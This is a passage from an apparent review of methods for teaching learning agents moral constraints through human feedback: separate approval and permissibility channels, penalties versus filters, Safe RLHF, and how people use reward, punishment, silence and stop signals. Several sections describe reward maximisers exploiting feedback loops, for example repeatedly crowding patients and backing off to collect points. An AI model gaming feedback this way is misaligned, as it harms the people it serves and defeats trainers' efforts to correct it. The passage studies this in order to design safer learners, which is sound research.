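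Suppose Ĥ predicts +0.5 for overtaking a patient and 0 for waiting. The robot overtakes, and the nurse sends −1, so the prediction was 1.5 too high. If the program corrects a fifth of the error each time, the prediction falls to 0.2. A second −1 lowers it to slightly below zero, so the robot then waits. When the nurse sends nothing, the program doesn't change its prediction, because she may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

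TAMER ignores the task reward. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, which adds up future rewards, it doesn't add up future approval, because a trainer who understands the task has already considered where an act will lead. In two test tasks, people with no programming expertise trained TAMER agents to a good policy in fewer attempts than standard learning algorithms needed. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes two extensions. One uses a deep neural network for Ĥ, and its agent outperformed its trainers at the task. The other restores the task reward and takes a weighted average of two policies, one learned from the trainer and one from the reward.

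Approval has only one scale, which is a problem for teaching ethics. The nurse may press "bad" because the robot is slow or because it has just hit somebody, and TAMER records the same number either way. If she gives a point for speed and takes one away for hitting somebody, the total is zero and the program learns nothing.

### STAR's second channel

Alkoby, Rath and Stone (2019), in *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork*, gave the trainer a separate button for acts that are unacceptable however effective they are. Their framework, STAR, learns one function that scores each act's effectiveness, as in TAMER, and another that labels the act 1 if it is permissible and 0 if it isn't. The agent passes the act it expects to be most effective to a "social filter". If the filter rejects that act, the agent tries the next most effective one until one passes. This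 only works if every situation offers at least one permissible act. Alkoby and colleagues assume that it does, and that the team agrees on its norms.

STAR was tested on a version of Tetris in which two agents take turns placing coloured blocks and work together to clear as many rows as possible. Each agent also likes some colours side by side and dislikes others. For example, a red block next to a blue one is worth −1 to the first agent and +2 to the second. Two social codes define which moves are permissible. Under the "global" code, a move is unacceptable only if it lowers the two agents' combined satisfaction. Under the "simple" code, a move is unacceptable if it harms another agent at all. If the second agent puts red next to blue, the global code permits the move because combined satisfaction rises by 1, but the simple code forbids it because the first agent loses 1.

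Alkoby and colleagues compared four feedback designs over the same ten games. In the parallel design, the agents received effectiveness feedback and social feedback on separate channels. Two other designs gave them only one of the two kinds. The blended design combined both kinds on one channel, as an ordinary TAMER trainer would if she cared about both. To keep the feedback consistent, a program replaced the human trainer and followed a policy that a person had taught it.

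Agents that received only social feedback made the largest share of permissible moves but cleared the fewest rows. Agents that received only effectiveness feedback cleared the most rows but made many unacceptable moves. When the two kinds of feedback were blended into one signal, the agents behaved nearly the same as they did without social feedback. When the two were kept in parallel channels, the agents learned from both, and in the last three games they came close to the highest score possible with permissible moves.

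This is good evidence that agents need to know which kind of objection they are receiving. It is weaker evidence about penalties in general, because the blended design treated the two kinds of feedback as interchangeable. Nobody tried a blend in which "unacceptable" counted for ten times as much as "ineffective". The social codes were also strictly yes-or-no, which suits a filter, and the programmed trainer never got tired or made mistakes.

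### Does the size of a punishment matter?

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) compared a penalty with something close to a filter in 25 text adventure games. Moral behaviour is hard to learn in these games because they reward immoral actions, which made up 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert players' walkthroughs. A team of students spent six months reading the games' source code and labelling every morally relevant event, rating its seriousness from 1 to 3, with theft rated 2 and murder 3.

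The artificial player chose among commands that a small language model suggested, and learned to estimate how many points each would eventually bring. In *reward shaping*, it lost 0.5 points of reward after every immoral act. In *policy shaping*, the program subtracted 10 from the estimated value of an immoral act before the player chose, which effectively banned it. Hendrycks and colleagues ran each method twice, once using the labels as an oracle and once using a language model to judge which commands were immoral.

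| Method | Average immorality score | Share of available points won |
|---|---|---|
| No moral signal | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping, oracle | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Reward shaping, language-model judge | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, language-model judge | 1.90 | 3.64% |

With an oracle, policy shaping looks far better, though part of the gap may arise because one method subtracts 0.5 and the other 10. In some Atari games, too, a penalty without blocking failed to eliminate the forbidden acts. Most of the gap disappears with the language-model judge, which scored only 63.4% on a hard test of everyday moral questions, because a filter helps little when its judge often misidentifies which acts are wrong.

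These players were weak even by the standards of the time and won under 4% of the available points, so their scores are little evidence of how a present-day system would behave. The design lesson is more relevant today. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that one advantage of reward shaping is that the penalty comes after the act and can take account of its consequences. For example, a command to open a valve may look harmless but flood the room below.

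Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, showed how the size of a punishment can stop mattering. Her agent keeps separate running estimates of future task reward and future punishment. It first finds the acts with the least expected punishment, then chooses the one among them with the highest expected reward. Raising the punishment for every violation from 1 point to 1,000 multiplies each policy's expected punishment by 1,000, but the policies stay in the same order, so the agent makes the same choice.

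The result depends on keeping the two estimates separate. Neufeld also tried an agent that combines them in a weighted sum. If some policy avoids all violations, a large enough weight will make the agent follow the best such policy, so a penalty can in principle do everything this ranking does. But somebody has to find that weight, and deciding how much the punishments should count is much the same problem as deciding how hard to punish.

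Her experiment used a small version of Pac-Man, in which eating a frightened ghost earns 200 extra points. A program acted as the trainer, checking each move against written norms, including one that counts eating a ghost as eating a person. The same program could also act as a filter, blocking forbidden moves while the finished agent played. The weighted and ranked agents learned identical behaviour, so one row covers both.

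| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Task reward only, with filter | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.000 |
| Trained with punishment | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Trained with punishment, with filter | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The punished agents still ate a ghost about once in seven games. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the best possible policy, not to whatever an agent has learned after 9,000 practice games. The filter prevented nearly all of these violations, but on its own it ruined the play of an agent that had learned to chase ghosts, because it blocked the agent at the last moment. Neufeld compares this to a car that drives up to a private road and has to turn back. A car that had learned about the restriction would have taken another route from the start.

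This suggests that the hospital robot should use the nurse's objections both to plan routes that avoid the narrow corridor when patients are walking there and to rule out the shove if it ends up in that corridor anyway.

### An adjustable mix

A designer may not want either extreme. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, built a film recommender of the kind that Rossi and Mattei describe and gave its owner a dial. The system first learns from a teacher's yes-or-no verdicts which films suit which age groups. Then it starts recommending, and from this point on it receives ratings but no further verdicts. For each option it computes

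$$\sigma \times \text{expected rating} + (1-\sigma) \times \text{expected permissibility}$$

and picks the highest total. At σ = 0 it follows only the learned constraints, and at σ = 1 only the ratings.

With 50,000 verdicts to learn from, the system broke the constraints in about 23,400 of its 50,000 recommendations at σ = 1. The number fell to about 2,200 at σ = 0.75 and to 525, or roughly 1%, at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.5, its ratings were almost as good as those of a system that had the constraints written in from the start. The teacher's verdicts were also more useful when the system asked about random options than about options it expected the teacher to accept. After 100,000 random questions, a system with σ = 0.25 made no violations.

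The second, harder test concerned doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. Balakrishnan and colleagues added an artificial rule that patients with two particular features should receive none. The system could gain extra reward only by breaking this rule, and at σ = 0.25 it did so about 75 times per 1,000 decisions. The dial is another form of penalty, and it works well for films largely because there are plenty of good films that a child may watch. When breaking the rule earns more reward, any setting above zero allows violations.

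### Two judgements for every answer

The same choice arises in training language models. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the assistant to score well on that model. This is close to TAMER's single button. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless, so a person choosing the better answer overall must somehow weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

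In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They used these judgements to train a reward model and a separate cost model, which scores unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. The assistant then learned to maximise reward while a Lagrange multiplier kept the average cost under a limit.

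Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 66.5% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges found the final model more helpful than the original. Those rounds also added new adversarial questions, so the whole drop can't be attributed to separation. But a direct comparison supports separation, since harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues trained on overall preferences about the first round's answers.

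They also tried seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5 or more did the same for harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the multiplier. A very large penalty is therefore a poor substitute for a filter when a model estimates the harm, because it magnifies every small difference in the estimates, even between answers that are all safe.

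The robot's costs are never negative, so an average of zero means no violations, but in Safe RLHF very safe answers have negative costs and can make up for harmful ones. For example, nine answers at −1 and one at +8 average −0.1, which is under a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every answer, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they settled for limiting the average, with an adjustable safety margin.

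Later work has extended the method and tried to make its limit more reliable. *Safe RLHF-V* applies the separation to models that handle images as well as text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF but argues that the original method offers no formal guarantee about how likely the finished model is to meet the limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses human preferences directly instead of fitting reward models, and proves that its multiplier methods converge to the best policy.

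Convergence still leaves the violations along the way. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the multiplier with a *barrier*. If m is the margin by which a policy stays within the limit, their method maximises

$$V_r + \beta \log m$$

where V with the subscript r is the total task reward, as before, and β sets the strength of the barrier. As the margin shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training pushes the policy back from the edge. The method also keeps each update small enough that it uses up at most half of the remaining margin. A policy with a margin of 0.4 may go down to 0.2 and then to 0.1, but it doesn't cross the line. The guarantee holds with high probability, and only if training starts from a policy that is already within the limit.

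Chen and colleagues tested this by freezing a language model with three billion parameters and training a small add-on with eight. A multiplier method broke the limit in 43.5% of its training steps, swinging back and forth much as the robot did in the worked example, while the barrier method never broke it. Helpfulness improved less with the barrier, rising from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 with the multiplier. The human judgements were simulated and only eight parameters were trained, so it is not yet clear how well the method would work in full-scale training. The limit also still applies only on average.

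### Norms that come in degrees

A strict filter treats every violation alike, and few people think about ethics that way. Alkoby and colleagues acknowledge that killing someone is worse than stealing a dollar, yet STAR gives both a zero. Ignoring severity can also make a system cautious about the wrong acts. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a second judge, which estimated how pleasant a situation was and banned acts that scored too low. The overall immorality score was worse with this judge than with their usual one (2.44 against 1.90), but the score for the most serious acts alone was better (0.040 against 0.054).

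Degrees of wrongness matter most when every option is wrong. Suppose a robot is in a narrow corridor with a patient in front of it and an emergency bed coming up behind. Moving forward would crowd the patient, and staying put would block the bed. A filter rejects both, which leaves the robot with no permitted action. The program that Neufeld used as a filter has a fallback for such cases, which recommends the act that violates the fewest norms.

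Her training method has no such fallback, and she describes two cases it handles badly. In the first, two norms conflict and one takes priority. The agent follows the stronger norm and isn't punished for breaking the weaker one, even if its own earlier choices caused the conflict. In the second, a duty arises only after a violation. For example, a robot that has knocked over a walking frame ought to stop and call the nurse. But if calling the nurse and driving off both count simply as "not what it should have done", they receive the same punishment, and the robot has no reason to prefer calling.

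Exceptions cause similar trouble. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) describe a home-care robot that must help someone shower, make her breakfast and remind her to take her medicine, all as quickly as possible. On most days breakfast should follow the shower, and medicine should follow breakfast except on fasting days. The robot may also let her linger over her coffee. They argue that a single reward that balances all this is very hard to design. They instead keep the norms separate and write them in a logic that can express obligations, permissions and probabilities, which gives the robot much more information than a yes-or-no signal.

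Moral disapproval can stay separate from the task reward in all of these cases. The cost channel can record how serious each harm is, so the robot can weigh crowding a patient against blocking an emergency bed without counting points for fast delivery. If the robot is carrying blood to a bleeding patient, arriving late is also a moral harm and belongs in the cost channel with the others.

A better argument for a softer signal is that trainers make mistakes. A filter enforces wrong prohibitions as strictly as right ones, and as the apple-tasting results showed, a learner that never tries an act gets no evidence that it is harmless. Under a modest penalty, the robot will sometimes pass a porter because the delivery is urgent, and the nurse can then approve. But the same penalty also lets it sometimes shove a patient. For serious harms, it makes more sense to keep the filter and have the robot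 ask about doubtful cases.

The second channel also means the nurse can press the wrong button. If a slow robot annoys her and she presses "unacceptable" when she means "ineffective", a penalty would make the robot slightly less likely to wait behind patients, but a filter would forbid it from ever doing so.

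## What do people mean when they reward or punish a learner?

When the nurse presses "bad", she may be taking away points that the robot should weigh against whatever it gains by carrying on. Or she may be telling the robot that it did the wrong thing, in which case the number of points hardly matters. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested which of the two people intend when they teach. Nearly everyone they studied taught as if telling the learner what was right or wrong, and kept doing so when it didn't work.

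### Two kinds of learner

Ho and colleagues define a learner for each hypothesis. A *reward maximiser* treats feedback as something to collect. If f is the trainer's feedback at each step, the value of taking act a in state s at time t is

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=f_t+\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma f_{t+1}+\gamma^2 f_{t+2}+\dots\right]$$

As before, Q is calculated as if the learner does its best afterwards, but here it adds up the trainer's feedback instead of the task reward. The discount γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later feedback count for less. In each state the learner takes the act with the highest Q.

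A *message reader* assumes that the trainer has a target policy π\* in mind and tries to work out what it is. After a history h of states, acts and feedback, it computes

$$P(\pi^*\mid h)\propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

Each candidate policy starts with some probability and gains or loses support according to how well it explains each piece of feedback. A reward for waiting supports the policies that wait in that situation. The learner then takes the act with the most support.

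If the only choice is whether to press a lever once, both learners do the same thing. They can behave differently when one act leads to another, because only the reward maximiser plans ahead for feedback.

### Reward cycles

Suppose a trainer wants a robot to walk down a corridor and through a door, where the run ends. She gives +1 for each step toward the door and −0.5 for each step back. From three steps away, walking straight in earns 3 points. But stepping forward and then back earns 0.5 and returns the robot to where it started, so it can repeat the loop. With no discount and no time limit, going through the door is never the best choice, because the robot can always earn more by looping once more first.

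Discounting future rewards helps only if the discount is steep. One step from the door, the robot can go in and take its last point now, or it can step back, return and then go in. The detour is worth −0.5 + γ + γ², where γ is the discount factor. This exceeds the 1 point for going straight in whenever γ is above about 0.82, and reinforcement learners commonly use values well above that.

The message reader treats each reward or punishment as evidence of what the trainer wants, rather than adding up the points. Suppose it starts out undecided between "go toward the door" and "go away from it", and assumes the trainer gets one response in ten wrong. After a reward for stepping forward, it is 90% confident in "toward". If it then steps back and gets −0.5, the punishment supports the same conclusion, so its confidence rises to about 99% and it walks to the door.

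The trainer can remove the loop by taking away more than 1 point for each backward step, or by rewarding only arrival, but she has to notice it first. Such a loop can be harmful when the robot is learning ethical constraints. If a nurse takes away half a point when the robot crowds a patient and gives a full point when it backs off, the robot can gain points by repeatedly crowding patients and backing off.

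### Teaching dogs and a child

Ho and colleagues built a task in which sensible messages create such loops. A virtual dog starts in one corner of a three-by-three grid and should follow a path to a house in the opposite corner without entering the four garden tiles. People respond to each step on a scale that runs from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to treats (+1).

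In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single steps, each taken by a different dog. Ho and colleagues added up the average responses along a six-step loop that goes up the path, cuts through the garden and returns to the start. The total was +1.20, so a reward maximiser would have kept repeating the loop, trampling the flowerbeds each time. The researchers had also asked people which sequences of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to nothing, and used those judgements to find that 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop with a net positive reward. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues, found only one person whose feedback suited a reward maximiser.

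People didn't all use reward and punishment the same way, though. In the 2019 analysis, 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Most of these 16 had described the goal correctly beforehand, so they hadn't misunderstood the task. They seem to have been grading whether a step was permissible, while the first group graded whether it was correct. A learner with a single feedback channel can't tell which of the two a person is grading.

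A second version, with 80 people, tested whether shocks and treats seem more like incentives than praise and scolding do. There was no detectable difference, with 36 of 40 people creating a loop when they used shocks and treats, and 35 of 40 when they used praise and scolding.

Each dog in these experiments took only one step, so nobody saw a dog exploit a loop. In the second set, people trained a single dog over several "days", and Ho and colleagues had scripted it to improve regardless of the feedback it received. After two perfect days it walked the six-step loop, and 37 people gave it +0.67 on average. Another 41 people saw seven perfect days before the loop and gave it +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. People do reduce their rewards as a learner improves, but even after seven perfect days they still rewarded the steps along the way.

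The third set used six real learning algorithms: four reward maximisers and two message readers. It had three versions, with 180 people in each. In the first, the learner was a dog that sometimes acted at random, and in the second, a dog that never did. In the third, it was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. People taught every kind of learner to stay mostly on the path, but they trained the message readers to finish the task much more reliably. The reward maximisers tended to stay on the path collecting praise without going in.

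The trainers did not reduce their rewards for intermediate steps any more for learners that exploited those rewards than for learners that didn't. In the first version, they even gave slightly more reward to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting such rewards. People were less successful at training the algorithms that were better at maximising reward.

This is strong evidence against treating ordinary people's feedback as a reward to maximise. It is less clear how often loops arise elsewhere, because Ho and colleagues designed the task to produce them. They also did not tell participants that the learner was a robot, and people might treat a machine differently.

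### Lessons that outlast the rewards

The two readings also differ in what happens when the trainer leaves. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. He keeps writing them after he graduates, when the mentor no longer reads his work. A pure reward maximiser would eventually stop, just as an animal stops visiting a tree that no longer has honey. If the robot waits behind patients only to earn the nurse's approval, it has no reason to wait once she goes off shift, but it still has a reason if it has learned that waiting is right.

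If punishment is mainly a message, it shouldn't have to hurt. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones if they communicate something. A conference version, *Punishment*, adds that people sometimes prefer harmless punishments, and that they expect a punishment to teach more when its meaning is easier to infer. These findings don't show how well such punishments actually work, but they suggest that a nurse who wants to make an objection stronger may try to make it clearer. A system that records only the size of the objection would not capture that change.

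### Feedback that depends on past behaviour

What a reward or punishment means can also depend on what the trainer has come to expect. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had people train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. For two rounds the dog was either bad (walking through the green), alright (avoiding the green but taking a long route) or good (taking the shortest permitted route). In the third round every dog took the long route, and people rated its first step from −50 to +50.

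| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average response to the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the *advantage function*,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

where Q is how well things go if the learner takes act a now and then follows its usual policy π, and V is how well they go if it follows that policy throughout. Suppose the nurse values shoving a patient at 0, squeezing past slowly at 4 and waiting at 10. If the robot nearly always shoves, V is close to 0, and squeezing past gets about +4. If it nearly always waits, V is close to 10, and squeezing past gets about −6. Waiting itself now gets almost nothing, because it is what she expects.

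Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses such feedback directly to adjust the policy. If θ (theta) stands for the numbers that determine the policy, each response changes them by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\, f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The fraction gives the direction that makes the act more likely, and it is larger for acts the learner seldom takes. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, and α sets the step size. The policy doesn't change when the nurse gives no feedback, so the nurse can stop praising good behaviour without undoing it.

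TAMER treats each response from the trainer as an estimate of an act's fixed worth, so a small reward can make the learner less likely to repeat the act. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to train a small wheeled robot with TAMER to stay still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects present, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove off, because the one small reward had lowered its estimate of what staying was worth. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH in under two minutes each, although the trainer was one of COACH's designers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learning from raw images in Minecraft.

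Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can perform suboptimally under three plausible kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was designed for. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

Relative feedback is a serious problem for learning constraints. On average, people punished the dog for taking the long way round when it had done as well or better before, even though it never touched a green tile and so broke no rule. A filter that forbids whatever the trainer punishes would have wrongly forbidden that route. Wrongly permitting an action is worse. If the nurse praises a robot for squeezing past a patient because it used to shove, the robot could learn that crowding patients is acceptable.

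### What silence means

A nurse who gives a robot no feedback may still mean something by it. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to chase off rats that approached from different sides of the screen. In two studies with volunteers, people mostly rewarded right acts and ignored wrong ones in 125 training sessions, used both reward and punishment in 93, mostly punished wrong acts and ignored right ones in 6, and seldom responded at all in 3. Many of these volunteers had experience of training dogs, which often relies on rewards alone. Paid online workers were far more likely to use both reward and punishment, whether the learner looked like a dog or a robot.

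Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer with three numbers. She misjudges an act with probability ε (epsilon), stays silent after an act she thinks right with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one she thinks wrong with probability μ⁻. The chance of silence is then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{after a right act:}&\quad (1-\varepsilon)\mu^{+}+\varepsilon\mu^{-}\\ \text{after a wrong act:}&\quad \varepsilon\mu^{+}+(1-\varepsilon)\mu^{-}\end{aligned}$$

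With an error rate of 5%, and silence probabilities of 0.1 or 0.9 depending on her habits, this gives:

| Trainer's habit | Silence after a right act | Silence after a wrong act |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 14% | 86% |
| Mostly punishes | 86% | 14% |
| Does both | 10% | 10% |

A trainer who mostly rewards is about six times as likely to stay silent after a wrong act as after a right one. The reverse is true of a trainer who mostly punishes. When a trainer does both, silence carries no information about whether the act was right.

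Their first algorithm, SABL, must be given these habits in advance. The second, I-SABL, infers them from situations where explicit feedback has already shown which act is right. If the nurse usually praises the robot for acts already shown to be right, her silence after another act probably means that act is wrong. In the first volunteer study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numbers. SABL ignored silence in this study, so the gain came from treating feedback as evidence. In the second study, I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in significantly fewer steps than SABL, which suggests that learning to interpret silence also helps.

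A learner that starts out permissive treats silence as approval, which is right if its trainer mostly punishes. Very few people in these studies trained that way, but they were teaching a task from scratch. A nurse supervising a robot that can already deliver medicines has less reason to praise each step. Her habits may also change. In the first volunteer study, trainers went from mostly rewarding to both rewarding and punishing in about 7% of sessions. The model also assumes that she saw the act, and she may not have.

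### Stricter with competent robots

The robot's record also affects when people step in. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm toward the right hole at any time. The robot was either competent, with a plan that would succeed in 75% of attempts, or incompetent, with a plan that would succeed in 25%. Its movements were either efficient, exaggerated to make the goal obvious early (which the field calls *legible*), or misleading. People believed the robot was learning from them, but it wasn't.

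People failed to correct only 2.8% of the competent robot's failures, compared with 11.3% of the incompetent robot's, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust the competent robot and let more of its mistakes through. People also made unnecessary corrections to 9.8% of the competent robot's successes, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. They stepped in earlier with the competent robot when its movements were efficient or legible. Legibility had no detectable effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed, though with ten people in each condition the study could have missed a modest effect.

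Their explanation is that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt. This fits the advantage function, since a failure is hardly worse than expected when the robot usually fails. It also complicates statistical models of when people press stop, which generally assume that the threshold doesn't depend on the robot's record. The nurse may therefore let more of the hospital robot's shoves pass early on, when the robot has the most to learn, and object to more harmless acts once it behaves well.

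Silence is harder to interpret here. Wang and colleagues report that failures made up 7.1% of the competent robot's uncorrected attempts and 4.1% of the incompetent robot's, and they warn against taking silence toward a competent robot as endorsement. But those figures don't fit their other results. The incompetent robot planned 48 failures per person, and if people missed 11.3% of them, about a quarter of its uncorrected attempts were failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the competent robot, which would make silence a less reliable sign of endorsement for the incompetent robot.

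### What a constraint learner should assume

A constraint learner should treat a punishment as evidence that the trainer thinks the act was wrong, not as a penalty it can accept in exchange for repeating the act. This is also the safer assumption if the trainer does mean the punishment as that kind of penalty. Ho and colleagues (2019) simulated trainers who used feedback purely as an incentive, and learners that interpreted feedback as a message also learned from them. Learners that treated feedback as a reward to maximise mostly struggled with simulated trainers who used it to send messages.

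But a trainer who signals "wrong" may only mean that the act was worse than usual. Before the learner treats a punished act as prohibited, it should consider how it had been behaving and whether the trainer has accepted the same act before. Praise for an improvement should change what the learner tends to do, but it should not count as permission. A separate button for unacceptable acts might solve much of this problem if people use it to judge acts against a fixed standard. None of these experiments tested whether people would use it this way, and the comparison that favoured STAR's two channels used a programmed trainer.

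The assumption fails when the punishment isn't meant for the learner. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* describes people who decide whether to punish partly by considering what observers will think of them. A nurse whose manager is watching might scold the robot for a harmless delay to show that she is in charge. A robot that always assumes she is teaching would wrongly conclude that such delays are forbidden.

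Letting the robot question the nurse's motives creates a different problem. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) studied what people conclude when they see an authority punish somebody. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment*, participants rated how wrong the act was and how selfish, biased and concerned with justice the authority was, and their existing beliefs about both affected how far the punishment changed their minds. Radkani and colleagues show that people can reach opposite conclusions from the same punishment by reasoning sensibly from different starting points. A robot that reasoned this way, and was already sure that squeezing past patients is harmless, could take the nurse's objection as a sign that she is unfair. It would then discount her objections to the acts it was most wrong about.

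## How does the system work out what a correction was about?

Even a robot that takes every objection at face value has to work out what the objection was about. Suppose the nurse presses stop as the robot comes up behind a patient with a walking frame. In the previous ten seconds the robot left the lift, sped up, drifted toward the wall and crossed a damp patch of floor. If it acts ten times a second, she could have minded any of 100 acts. The robot could also combine speed, the wall, the damp floor, the patient and the frame into 31 rules of the form "never carry on when all of these are present". And she may have been objecting to something that hadn't happened yet, such as a collision she wanted to prevent. Researchers call the task of tracing feedback to its cause *credit assignment*.

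### A formula for the stop button

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, start with a guess about when a trainer presses stop. In their model, the probability of a stop in state s is

$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\left(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\right]\right)$$

Here c is the danger of each act, and the expectation is over the robot's future acts under its policy π, or under the policy the trainer believes it has. The discount γ is the trainer's, and can differ from the one the robot uses for its own rewards. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023), a poster on the same work, describes α as the trainer's "worriedness" and the discount as how far ahead she reasons.

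With α = 1 and a single harm of cost 1 ahead, the formula gives these chances of a stop at any one step:

| Steps until the harm | Discount 0.8 | Discount 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

The simulated trainer decides anew at every step whether to stop the robot, so the chance that she has already stopped it grows as it approaches the harm. This chance passes one half by the time the robot is 8 steps from the harm if her discount is 0.8, and about 210 steps away if it is 0.98. The higher discount makes her more far-sighted, so she prevents more harm, but her stop could be about anything in the next few hundred steps.

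The formula also contains only the product of α and c, so a very worried nurse responding to a minor harm produces the same stops as a calm nurse responding to a serious one. Poletti and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that α is 1. The assumption matters because their robot subtracts the estimated cost from its task reward, so an underestimate can lead it to accept the harm in exchange for the reward.

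The robot starts with an estimated cost of zero everywhere, which makes it permissive at first. It describes each situation by a list of features and computes the cost as a weighted sum of them. After each run, it records where the trainer stopped it and where she didn't, then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the weights, favouring those that make her behaviour more likely. An exact answer is impractical to calculate with many weights, so the robot uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The algorithm proposes a small random change to the weights, keeps it if the new weights explain the evidence better, and sometimes keeps it if they do slightly worse. The weights it passes through approximate the range of plausible costs.

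Suppose the nurse stops the robot when it is one step from a damp patch and five steps from a patient, and the two are equally likely explanations at first. With a discount of 0.8, the chance of a stop was 55% if she minds the damp patch and 28% if she minds the patient, so the probability that the floor was the problem rises to 66%. Later the robot comes within a step of the same damp patch with nobody ahead, and she does nothing. The chance of that was 45% if she minds damp floors and 100% if she doesn't, so the patient becomes the likelier explanation, at 53%. A second approach without a stop raises this to about 72%. Provided she was watching, the two times she did nothing shift the estimate more than the stop did.

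Poletti and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, with one goal and five fixed hazards. A robot that had already learned to reach the goal went through 100 interactions with a simulated trainer, which gave ten pieces of feedback in each. Afterwards the robot collected about five times as much reward as the best of three robots trained without that feedback, and committed fewer violations. But the simulated trainer followed the exact formula the robot assumed, so the test shows that the inference works when the formula is right. Hitting a hazard also sent the robot back to the start, so avoiding hazards helped it reach the goal, whereas the hospital robot gains time by shoving.

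In a test of whether people's behavior matches the formula, 100 volunteers watched nine videos of a robot that hit at most one hazard in each, and reported whether and when they would stop it. The paper compares stopping times for four of the videos. In three of them, at least one of four discounts gave a time close to the volunteers' median, and in the fourth none did. This is modest support, since the fit allows a different discount for each video and a robot would have to use the same one throughout.

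### Blame spread over a whole segment

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), a method that requires less of the trainer than stopping the robot. The trainer watches a recording of a run, which the program has cut into segments, and labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. Unlike a stop, the label doesn't mark a particular moment, so the robot has to work out which steps in the segment made it unsafe.

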